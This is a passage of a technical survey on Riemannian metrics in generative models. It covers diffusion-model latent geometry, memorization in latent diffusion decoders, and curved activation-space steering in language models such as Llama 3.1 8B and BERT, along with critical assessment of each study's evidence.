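| Features for single images | 0.387 | 0.566 | 0.915 | 0.479 |

On CIFAR-10, the distance based on class scores was the worst for finding the same image in another network but the best for transferring a classifier. With only ten classes, the scores contain a lot of information about what kind of object an image shows but little about which image it is. The results varied widely between pairs of networks, but they show that two networks can agree closely under one distance and hardly at all under another.

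The analyst therefore has to decide which differences between data points should count, how to measure them, and how strongly to penalize uncertain regions. For decoders that output probabilities, the Fisher metric is a standard choice. Some latent metrics do not require this decision because they do not use the decoder. *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration* includes several, which use the positions of the training codes or the spread the encoder assigns to them. These metrics take less computation, but the theorem does not cover them because, like the RBF network, they can depend on how a training run arranges the codes.

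## Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image from random noise by removing the noise in many small steps. Its training images are mixtures

x_t = α_t x₀ + σ_t ε,

where x₀ is a clean image, ε is a list of independent normal random numbers, and t is the noise level, from 0 (clean) to T (almost pure noise). A network learns to estimate the noise in x_t. The estimate also gives the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images and points towards more probable ones. To generate an image, a program starts from noise at level T, removes a little of the estimated noise, and repeats this until t = 0. One version adds fresh noise at every step, so one starting point can lead to many images. Another is deterministic, and a program can run it backwards to find the noise that produces a given image.

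In both versions, the starting noise and every noisy image in between have as many numbers as the final image, so each noise level has its own full-sized space, unlike the small latent space of a VAE. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion compress images with an autoencoder and run diffusion on the codes, but even these codes have 16,384 numbers.

### Directions at the network's bottleneck

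Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, defined a metric on noisy images using the denoising network, a U-Net that shrinks its input to a bottleneck and then expands it again. They used Euclidean distance between bottleneck activations because earlier work had found the bottleneck space to be locally linear. The induced metric is G = JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of the map from the noisy image x_t to the bottleneck activations.

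J is too large to compute, so Park and colleagues use repeated multiplication to find the directions that G stretches most, much as Wang and Ponce did for GANs. They start from random directions, multiply them by J and then by Jᵀ, make the results perpendicular and of length 1 again, and repeat. Finding 50 directions took three to four minutes on one graphics card.

To edit a photograph, they run the deterministic process backwards to obtain its noise, denoise to a chosen level, change the noisy image once, and finish denoising. The change is not the direction v itself but

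γ[ε̂(x_t + v) − ε̂(x_t)],

where ε̂ is the network's noise estimate and γ sets the strength. This gave similar edits to adding v directly, with better image quality, though they do not know why.

The edits changed attributes such as age, species and texture. Random directions badly distorted the images, but projecting those directions onto the 50 strongest ones produced clean changes, such as a new pose. Edits at level T made coarse changes, while edits at 0.6T affected details such as facial expression or the colour of a nose. The directions also changed from broad patterns at high noise to fine ones at low noise.

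The directions also differed more between images as denoising went on. Park and colleagues took 15 images and measured the angles between the spaces that each image's 50 directions span at the bottleneck. The spaces were most alike at T, the start of denoising, where a direction found for one photograph also worked on others. At 0.6T, directions transferred less well.

In Stable Diffusion, the text prompt changes J and therefore the directions. With the prompt "lion", all the strongest directions made an animal more like a lion. Across 50 captions, similar captions gave similar spaces. Below about 0.7T, the spaces for different captions grew closer, so the text had less influence on the late steps.

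These edits are selected examples that people judged by eye, and some failed. Adding a beard turned a woman into a man, and some directions in Stable Diffusion caused abrupt changes. The bottleneck also lacks some of the information the network uses. Saito and Matsubara (2025) point out in *Be Tangential to Manifold* that a U-Net has shortcuts that carry information around the bottleneck.

### Why the full decoder gives only fades

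A more obvious choice is to treat the whole deterministic process as a decoder f from noise to images. Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues (2025), in *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models*, prove that its geodesics are only fades between images, as in the comparison of retrained models, and therefore useless for studying the data. Suppose that f is invertible and that noise and images both have D numbers. Under G = JᵀJ, the length of a path through noise space is the Euclidean length of the decoded path, so between images a and b it is at least ‖a − b‖. The straight segment

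(1 − s)a + sb, with s from 0 to 1,

has exactly this length. Because f is invertible, the noise path f⁻¹((1 − s)a + sb) exists and decodes to the segment, so it is the geodesic, whatever images the model learned from.

The proof requires every image on the segment to have a latent code. A VAE with 32 latent numbers can produce only a 32-dimensional surface of images, and the segment usually leaves that surface. The near-straight geodesics in some VAEs are therefore an experimental finding, and they are nearly straight in latent space, not pixel space.

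The objection does not apply to the metric of Park and colleagues either, because they measure length at the bottleneck. A straight line there need not correspond to a fade between noisy images, since the map to the bottleneck is nonlinear. They also use the metric only to find directions at single points, not to compute shortest paths.

Karczewski and colleagues conclude that the full decoder's metric carries no meaningful geometric information. This is right for distances and curvature, but magnification still depends on the data. An ideal decoder f turns the noise density p_T into the image density q, so the magnification factor at the noise z is p_T(z)/q(f(z)). This factor reflects how probable images are, not the shape of the surface near which they lie.

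In a latent diffusion model, the fade is between two codes, which the autoencoder's decoder turns into images. If one measures length in pixels after decoding, the geodesics are those of the decoder, because the diffusion process is invertible and so only changes the coordinates of the codes.

### Noisy image and noise level together

Karczewski and colleagues instead use the version of denoising that adds fresh noise. It gives each noisy image x_t a distribution p(x₀ | x_t) over the clean images that could have produced it, and the Fisher information metric measures how quickly this distribution changes. At noise level T, the noisy image contains almost no information about the clean one, so the distribution is nearly the same everywhere and the metric is close to zero. They therefore combine the noisy image and the noise level into a single point (x_t, t) in a (D + 1)-dimensional space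 they call spacetime. A path between two clean images can then pass through noisier ones.

Such a path would normally be very hard to measure, because the distributions have no simple formula. By Bayes' rule, however, p(x₀ | x_t) is proportional to

q(x₀) exp(−‖x_t − α_t x₀‖²/2σ_t²).

Expanding the square leaves one term linear in x₀ and one proportional to ‖x₀‖², which makes the distributions an exponential family. For such a family, the squared Fisher length of a short step is approximately (η′ − η)·(μ′ − μ), where a prime marks the end of the step and

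η = (α_t x_t/σ_t², −α_t²/2σ_t²),

μ = (E[x₀ | x_t], E[‖x₀‖² | x_t]).

The first average in μ is the denoised image, which the network estimates. The second can be computed from how the denoised image responds to small changes in the noisy one, and a random probe can estimate this response. Measuring a path of N points therefore takes about N evaluations of the denoiser and its derivative, without simulating the denoising process. Gradient descent can then shorten the path.

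If each "image" is one number from a standard normal distribution, every denoising distribution is normal, and the distances are the same as in the earlier one-pixel example. The shortest path between denoising distributions with means 0 and 1 and standard deviation 0.1 again has length 5.59. With α_t = 1, the standard deviation of the noise along this path rises from 0.10 to 0.40 at the halfway point, then falls back to 0.10. The length grows to 12.0 if the denoising distributions at the ends have standard deviation 0.01, and to 18.6 if they have 0.001. The distance between two noise-free images is infinite, so Karczewski and colleagues start and end their paths at a small noise level, and the distances depend on that level.

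They call the length of the shortest path the Diffusion Edit Distance, because the path adds enough noise to remove the details specific to one image and then denoises towards the other. The less alike two photographs were, the noisier the middle of the path. But for 200 pairs from ten ImageNet classes, the distance had a correlation of only about −0.07 with the perceptual distance LPIPS, and 0.53 with a standard measure of structural similarity. It is also much slower to compute than either.

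The most convincing test used alanine dipeptide, a small molecule with two stable shapes. The task was to find paths between them that avoid improbable, high-energy shapes. The geodesic gives a sequence of denoising distributions, which a simulated random motion follows in turn. Over 1,000 paths, the highest energy along the path averaged 37.4, close to the theoretical minimum of 36.4, while three existing methods averaged 42.5, 58.1 and 66.2. The best of those three needed 1.29 billion energy evaluations. The geodesic method needed 16 million, plus 16 million to create training data, or about 40 times fewer in total. Karczewski and colleagues overstate this reduction as "several orders of magnitude".

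Esteban-Casadevall, Karczewski and colleagues prove in *On the Fisher Geometry of Diffusion Models' Latent Space* that, under mild assumptions, distances do not depend on the noise schedule, which sets how quickly the model adds noise. A likely reason is that η depends only on x_t/α_t and α_t/σ_t, so a new schedule mainly relabels the noise levels. The paper also links curvature to abrupt changes during denoising. *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models* instead estimates a Fisher metric from generated samples, and describes a fractal pattern of abrupt transitions in a diffusion model's latent space.

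### Metrics that keep paths near the data

Other proposals define the metric at one noise level and make paths longer when they leave the data. *Probability Density Geodesics in Image Diffusion Latent Space* (Yu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) makes the length of a step inversely proportional to the probability density. *What's Inside Your Diffusion Model?* (Azeglio and Di Bernardo, 2025) uses the metric I + λssᵀ, where s is the score. Saito and Matsubara use G = JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of the score.

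If noisy images are normally distributed in the plane around the origin, with standard deviation 1 horizontally and 0.1 vertically, the score at (x, y) is (−x, −100y).

- **Score Jacobian:** G is diagonal with entries 1 and 10,000, so a step across the line is 100 times as long as the same step along it. The shortest path from (−1, 0.1) to (1, 0.1) stays 0.1 from the line.
- **Density:** The density is 65 percent higher on the line than 0.1 away from it, so the shortest path bends towards the line.
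- **Score direction:** At (0, 0.1) the metric penalizes steps across the line, as intended. At (1, 0) the score points along the line, so it penalizes steps in that direction instead.

The Fisher metric is larger along the line than across it, the opposite of the score Jacobian. If the clean images lie exactly on the line and the spread across it is all noise, the Fisher metric at this noise level has entries 99 along the line and 0 across it, because denoising removes any step across the line. The Fisher metric measures how much the denoised image changes, while the metric of Saito and Matsubara measures how far a path strays from the data. Two very different images can be close together under their metric, so it is better suited to choosing a path between images than to measuring how much they differ.

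Saito and Matsubara's geodesics map to straight lines in the space of scores, for the same reason that the full decoder's geodesics are fades between images. These lines are useful because the scores depend on the data. The problem with the full decoder therefore comes from combining equal input and output dimensions with Euclidean distance between images, not from the equal dimensions alone.

They tested the paths on video by giving Stable Diffusion the first and third of three consecutive frames and comparing the midpoint of each path with the real second frame. The table shows the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000.

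| Path | Natural scenes (21 clips) | People (56) | Buildings (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line between noisy images | 12.1 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| Arc that keeps the noise level | 15.4 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Density metric | 13.3 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| Score direction | 30.2 | 11.6 | 12.7 |
| Score Jacobian | 8.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Images interpolated with the density metric also lost fine texture, which fits earlier evidence that the most probable images tend to be overly smooth. The result for the score direction comes from Saito and Matsubara's own reimplementation, with λ so large that nearly all length lies in one direction. They did not test the spacetime metric or a plain fade between the two frames.

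Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation needed to find such paths. *Walking the Score Manifold* (2026) combines Saito and Matsubara's metric with a network that learns to output the paths, which avoids a separate search for each new pair of images. *Riemannian Metric Matching for Scalable Geometric Modeling of Distributions* (2026) trains a network to output a metric directly, which avoids differentiating the score.

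### The image decoder of a latent diffusion model

The autoencoder in a latent diffusion model has the same kind of induced metric as an ordinary VAE. In *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space*, Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025) found much more stretching at some codes than at others. They measured it by the logarithm of the magnification factor, approximated from the 20 largest stretch factors. This measure varied widely between images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but was almost uniform for the aligned faces of CelebA.

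They then tested whether this distortion affects which training images the diffusion model memorizes. They used a membership attack, a method for distinguishing training images from unseen ones, whose success indicates memorization. When they divided the images into four groups by distortion, the attack worked better on the more distorted groups in all four data sets, though on ImageNet this held only above a certain noise level. The differences were large for CIFAR-10 and small for CelebA.

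Rao and colleagues also ranked the individual numbers in a code by the diagonal entries of G and left out the lowest 40 percent when computing the attack's score. This improved all four attacks on all six data sets in this test. For the best attack on CIFAR-10, the chance of ranking a random training image above a random unseen one rose from 89.1 to 91.3 percent, while leaving out 40 percent at random lowered it to 86.4 percent.

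The link between distortion and memorization is a correlation. Distortion also correlated with the amount of fine detail in an image (0.72 on CIFAR-10 and 0.64 on ImageNet), and detailed images may be easier to memorize for other reasons. The diffusion model trains on the codes without using the decoder, so any effect must come from how the autoencoder arranges the codes.

Gu, Mardani and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Latent Diffusability via Fisher Geometry*, analyse how this arrangement affects denoising. For codes with k numbers and added noise of variance τ, the lowest achievable squared error grows with τ at the rate

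k − 2τI + τ²R,

where I is the average squared length of the score and R is the average sum of the squared entries of its Jacobian. R is thus the average trace of Saito and Matsubara's metric. An encoder that preserves lengths along the data surface also preserves a version of I measured within that surface. R depends in addition on how sharply the encoder and the data surface bend, so evening out the stretch factors may not be enough to make codes easy to denoise. In experiments with several autoencoders on faces and ImageNet, both quantities tracked several measures of image quality.

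## Language models: paths through activation space

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. At each token, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024). Some concepts have values that form a scale or a cycle. In several models, the activations for the seven days of the week lie in order around a loop in activation space, with Sunday next to Monday. This loop does not fit the assumption, common among researchers, that a concept corresponds to one direction in that space.

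A plot of such a loop doesn't show that the model uses it, because the loop could have no effect on later layers. Steering tests for an effect by changing the activations while the model runs and observing the output. The usual method adds a fixed vector, which moves the activations in a straight line. If the activations from ordinary text lie on a curve, the straight line between two of them passes through activations that ordinary text never produces.

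*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a study of how models represent quantities, starts from activations for which the model predicts numbers with a mean of 300 and moves them until the mean is 500. Moving them in a straight line makes the predicted distribution much too wide by the time its mean reaches 500, while moving them along the curve of natural activations keeps the distribution at roughly its original width.

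### Distance along a concept's curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, suggest that a model represents a concept with a single scale as a curve through several dimensions because linear operations, which make up much of a layer's computation, can then compute more functions of it. If a quantity z between 0 and 1 is represented along a straight line, a linear operation can compute only multiples of z plus a constant, whereas from the curve (z, z²) it can also compute z − z², which is largest at z = 1/2.

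They also prove a result about cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two activation vectors are. Scale all vectors to length 1, and suppose that for nearby values of a concept the similarity depends only on their distance d, through a smooth function g(d²) that starts at 1 and decreases. The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so for small d it is

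2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d².

Every small step along the concept therefore becomes √(−2g′(0)) times as long in activation space. The length of a path is the sum of its steps, so it grows by the same factor, and shortest paths between concept values become shortest paths between activations. For the Gaussian kernel, this factor is 1/σ.

The theorem requires the similarity to depend on d alone, and the experiments test this. Words are discrete, so there is no Jacobian to compute. Modell and colleagues instead link each activation vector to its nearest neighbours and measure the shortest route through the links. In GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, the years 1900 to 1999 lay along a curve in almost perfect order. Distances along the curve fitted a logarithmic scale, log(2019 − year), with a correlation of 0.99, rather than being proportional to the number of years between two dates. On that scale,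 the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

Modell and colleagues chose this scale after the plain one had failed, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The plain circular distance did fit days of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, with a correlation of 0.97. The evidence for colours was weak. The fits to text embeddings also required first projecting the vectors onto a few dimensions, and the discarded dimensions often had clear structure. A single false neighbour link between distant parts of a curve creates a shortcut that can make many distances wrong.

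### Three geometries for steering

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) treat steering as a choice of metric on activation space. They define three metrics, each giving a different shortest path between two concepts.

The flat metric is the identity matrix, and its shortest paths are the straight lines of ordinary steering.

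The density metric makes steps longer where natural activations are rare, in the same form as one of the ambient metrics that Arvanitidis and colleagues designed:

G(h) = I / (αρ(h) + β),

where ρ(h) is proportional to the density of natural activations at h, and α and β are positive constants. Suppose that ρ is 1 on a circle of radius 1 and 0 inside it, with α = 1 and β = 0.01. Between opposite points, the straight line then has length 20 and the path around the circle only 3.13, so the shortest path follows the natural activations.

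The pullback metric is G = JᵀMJ + εI, where J is the Jacobian of the map from activations to output probabilities. For M, Wurgaft and colleagues use the Hellinger distance,

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖/√2,

where √p lists the square roots of the probabilities. For small changes this is the Fisher length divided by √8.

The shortest pullback path depends on which outputs it may pass through. If all distributions are allowed, the shortest path from certainty about Monday to certainty about Thursday blends the two days and has length 1.11. The path that passes through certainty about Tuesday and then Wednesday has length 3.33. To get a path that visits the days in order, Wurgaft and colleagues measure lengths only along a curve of the model's natural outputs. When they tried targets without this restriction in an experiment with a video model, the matching activations left the curve of natural activations.

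The density and pullback metrics are part of the theory in this work, but the experiments compute neither. The experiments replace the density with a curve fitted through average activations, and the Jacobian with a search for activations that produce chosen outputs.

### Weekdays, months, letters and ages

The main experiments use Llama 3.1 8B and questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" There are 49 questions about weekdays, 84 about months, 48 about letters and 909 about ages. Wurgaft and colleagues took the activations at the last token in layer 28, reduced them to 64 principal components and averaged them over all questions with the same answer. They fitted a smooth curve through these averages and a second curve to the average output distributions, which contain the probability of each possible answer and the combined probability of all other tokens.

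They first compared distances along the two curves, which are isometric up to scale if the distances are proportional. Then they steered from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the activation curve or along a straight line. At each step they measured how far the output was from the nearest point on the output curve, using −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero for identical distributions. The sum of these distances is the energy of the path, and a low energy means the outputs resemble natural ones.

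In a third test, they reversed the direction by choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. An R² score measures how closely these activations follow the activation curve.

| Measure | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with distance along the output curve | | | | |
| – distance along the activation curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
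| – straight-line activation distance | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Energy when steering | | | | |
| – along the activation curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| – along a straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Closeness to the activation curve (R²) | | | | |
| – activations found from outputs | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| – straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Steering along the curve shifted the probability through neighbouring answers in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Steering along a straight line made the probability jump between non-neighbouring answers, and near the middle of the line unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any single answer.

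### How strong is the evidence for an isometry?

The high correlations are weaker evidence of matching geometry than they appear. A curve has no intrinsic curvature, so the distances along two curves can differ only because of the gaps between neighbouring answers. Distances between far-apart answers add up many gaps, whose differences partly cancel. If the gaps between the 91 ages varied by 20 percent, independently on the two curves, the distances would still correlate at about 0.999. The result for ages therefore shows that the answers are fairly evenly spaced on both curves, but not that individual gaps match. The same correlation is stronger evidence for letters because there are fewer of them, while the 0.89 for months is compatible with considerable distortion.

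The lower correlations for straight-line distance come from an uneven comparison between straight-line distances in activation space and distances along a curve in output space. They show that the activation curve bends, but showing that outputs follow the curve better than the straight line would also require straight-line distances between outputs.

Surfaces could provide a stricter test because they can have intrinsic curvature. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the nodes of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words. From this prompt alone, the model's activations took on the structure of the grid. Distances along the fitted activation and output surfaces correlated at 0.99, both for this grid and for a 9 × 9 cylinder. For straight-line distances, the correlations were 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder. Steering horizontally across the grid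 left the vertical position almost unchanged, and vice versa.

However, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted both surfaces using the true grid positions. They also measured distances along straight lines in the grid's coordinates, which need not be the shortest paths on a curved surface. The test therefore compares the lengths of matching lines rather than geodesic distances.

They repeated the analysis on a small model that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Distances along the activation and output curves correlated at 0.99, but the two curves were bound to be related because they computed the "output", a distribution over car positions, from the activations' distances to points on the activation curve. The decoded frames are better evidence, since they showed the car moving smoothly when steering followed the activation curve and blurred when it followed a straight line.

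The steering results avoid some of these problems because they test effects on the model. But the two methods differ in more than their paths. Steering along a straight line replaced all 4,096 activations, whereas steering along the curve replaced only the 64 main components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activations. Keeping those activations could by itself make the output more natural.

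The search from outputs to activations is the more convincing part. For weekdays, the output has only seven independent numbers, while the search could vary 32 components, so at least 25 directions had no first-order effect on the output. The path still ended up much closer to the activation curve than a straight line, although nothing in the weekday search forced it towards the curve. For the other three tasks, the search also penalized changes in the size of the activations. A straight line across a loop tends to shrink them, so this penalty may have pushed the path outwards towards the curve.

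### Metrics from a separately trained network

*Curveball Steering* computes an induced metric from an ensemble of VAEs trained on the language model's activations, so the metric describes the surfaces that the VAEs' decoders learned. For pairs of activations, the paper divides the geodesic length by the straight-line distance between their latent codes, and treats ratios far above 1 as evidence that activation space is not flat.

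This ratio does not measure curvature, because its two lengths are in different units. The geodesic length is in units of activation, but the distance between latent codes has no fixed scale. A decoder that multiplied every code by 5 would produce a flat surface but a ratio of 5 for every pair. Dividing the geodesic length by the straight-line distance between the decoded activations would put both lengths in the same units.

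The steering method, which doesn't use this metric, maps the activations into about 20 dimensions with a polynomial kernel, adds a fixed vector there and maps the result approximately back to activation space. The activations therefore move along a curve that depends on where they start. The study compared this method with linear steering for eight behaviours in two small language models, letting the steering strength vary. The kernel method had the larger effect in ten of the sixteen comparisons, linear steering had the larger effect in five, and one was a tie.

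The effects varied greatly. In Llama 3.2 1B, the new method raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for linear steering, but raised a rudeness score by 26 points out of 100, compared with 86 for linear steering. These results support trying nonlinear steering, but they do not test the learned metric because the steering does not follow geodesics.

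*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* finds paths using a learned metric. It trains an encoder on the language model's activations so that distances between codes match the Hellinger distances between the model's outputs. A search then starts from a straight line and shortens it under the metric the encoder induces. The method requires a list of possible answers, but it doesn't require labeling individual prompts or deciding whether the concept is a line or a loop.

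The encoder is a substitute for the rest of the language model. For weekdays, the study checked this substitute by computing the exact pullback metric, differentiating through the last three layers, which took about three minutes per path instead of 30 seconds. On average, the paths from the two metrics were only 0.2 percent of the endpoint distance apart. This is direct evidence that the paths agree, but both searches start from the same straight line, and the study does not report how that line performs in the full activation space. The paths would agree just as well if both had barely moved from it.

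The same gap affects the main results. The table gives the energy of three kinds of path. These values are not comparable with the energies above because the set-ups differ.

| Path | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 64 components | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Curve through labelled averages, 64 components | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Learned metric, all 4,096 activations | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |

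The first two rows provide the comparison missing from the work of Wurgaft and colleagues, because both methods replace the same 64 components. The curve has no consistent advantage. However, neither path steered the model well, so this is not a clear refutation. For weekdays, a weekday was the most probable next token at only 4 to 5 percent of the steps, which left little behaviour to compare.

With the learned metric and full replacement, a weekday was the most probable token at every step, and the target's probability at the end of the path rose from 0.05 to 0.20. This rise must come from replacing all the activations, because every route between the same two points gives the same final probability. When the study trained encoders within the 64 components, the metric made no visible difference. The energy was within 0.001 of the straight line's in all 22 combinations of encoder and task.

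The learned metric did worse on letters and ages. On ages, the steered model passed through only 14 percent of the values between the start and the target, compared with 95 percent for the labelled curve. The study suggests that the encoder's geometry differs from the model's when there are many possible answers. The choice of output distance could also explain the result. Hellinger distance never exceeds 1, so it hardly distinguishes a change of 10 years from one of 80, and the shortest path blends the start and target ages directly. Even an exact pullback metric would have this problem if paths could pass through any output distribution.

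*FishBack* (2026) also objects to deriving the geometry from data, which is the approach used for the labelled curves and in *Curveball Steering*. It instead derives a Fisher metric in closed form from the language model itself.

### A matrix that is not the pullback metric

Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, illustrate a common slip. They trained an encoder that maps BERT's 768 activations for each token to 64 numbers. The induced metric JᵀJ on the activations is a 768 × 768 matrix with at least 704 null directions. Their method instead uses the 64 × 64 matrix

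(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹,

which is invertible and which they call a pullback metric. In a remark they concede that the name is "an abuse of language" and that the strict pullback is degenerate.

The induced metric JᵀJ gives the squared length of the output change that an input step produces, while the inverse of JJᵀ gives the squared length of the shortest input step that produces a given output change. For the map (x₁, x₂, x₃) ↦ (x₁, 2x₂), JᵀJ is diagonal with entries 1, 4 and 0, so a step in x₂ doubles in length and a step in x₃ has length zero. The inverse of JJᵀ is diagonal with entries 1 and ¼, because a change of 1 in the second output requires an input step of ½. The direction that the map stretches most therefore has the smallest entry in this second matrix, and x₃, which the map ignores, has no entry.

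Konior and colleagues computed this matrix for every token in a sentence, averaged the matrices with a method suited to their geometry, and trained a classifier on the averages. The table compares this classifier with one trained on the ordinary average of BERT's activations. The score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

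| Task | Ordinary average | Matrices, untrained encoder | Matrices, trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.782 |
| Is the everyday claim true? | 0.646 | 0.667 | 0.685 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.591 | 0.615 | 0.632 |

The slip hardly affects these scores, because the averaging method treats a matrix and its inverse alike. Apart from the effect of small added constants, JJᵀ would work equally well. But the scores are weak evidence about distances between BERT's activations. An encoder with random weights gives more than half of the improvement on every task, and its Jacobian contains nothing learned from language. Konior and colleagues attribute most of the gain to how they combine the matrices. The matrices are useful features for a classifier, partly because a nonlinear map's Jacobian varies with the position of each token,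 but they do not show that BERT's activations lie on a curved surface.
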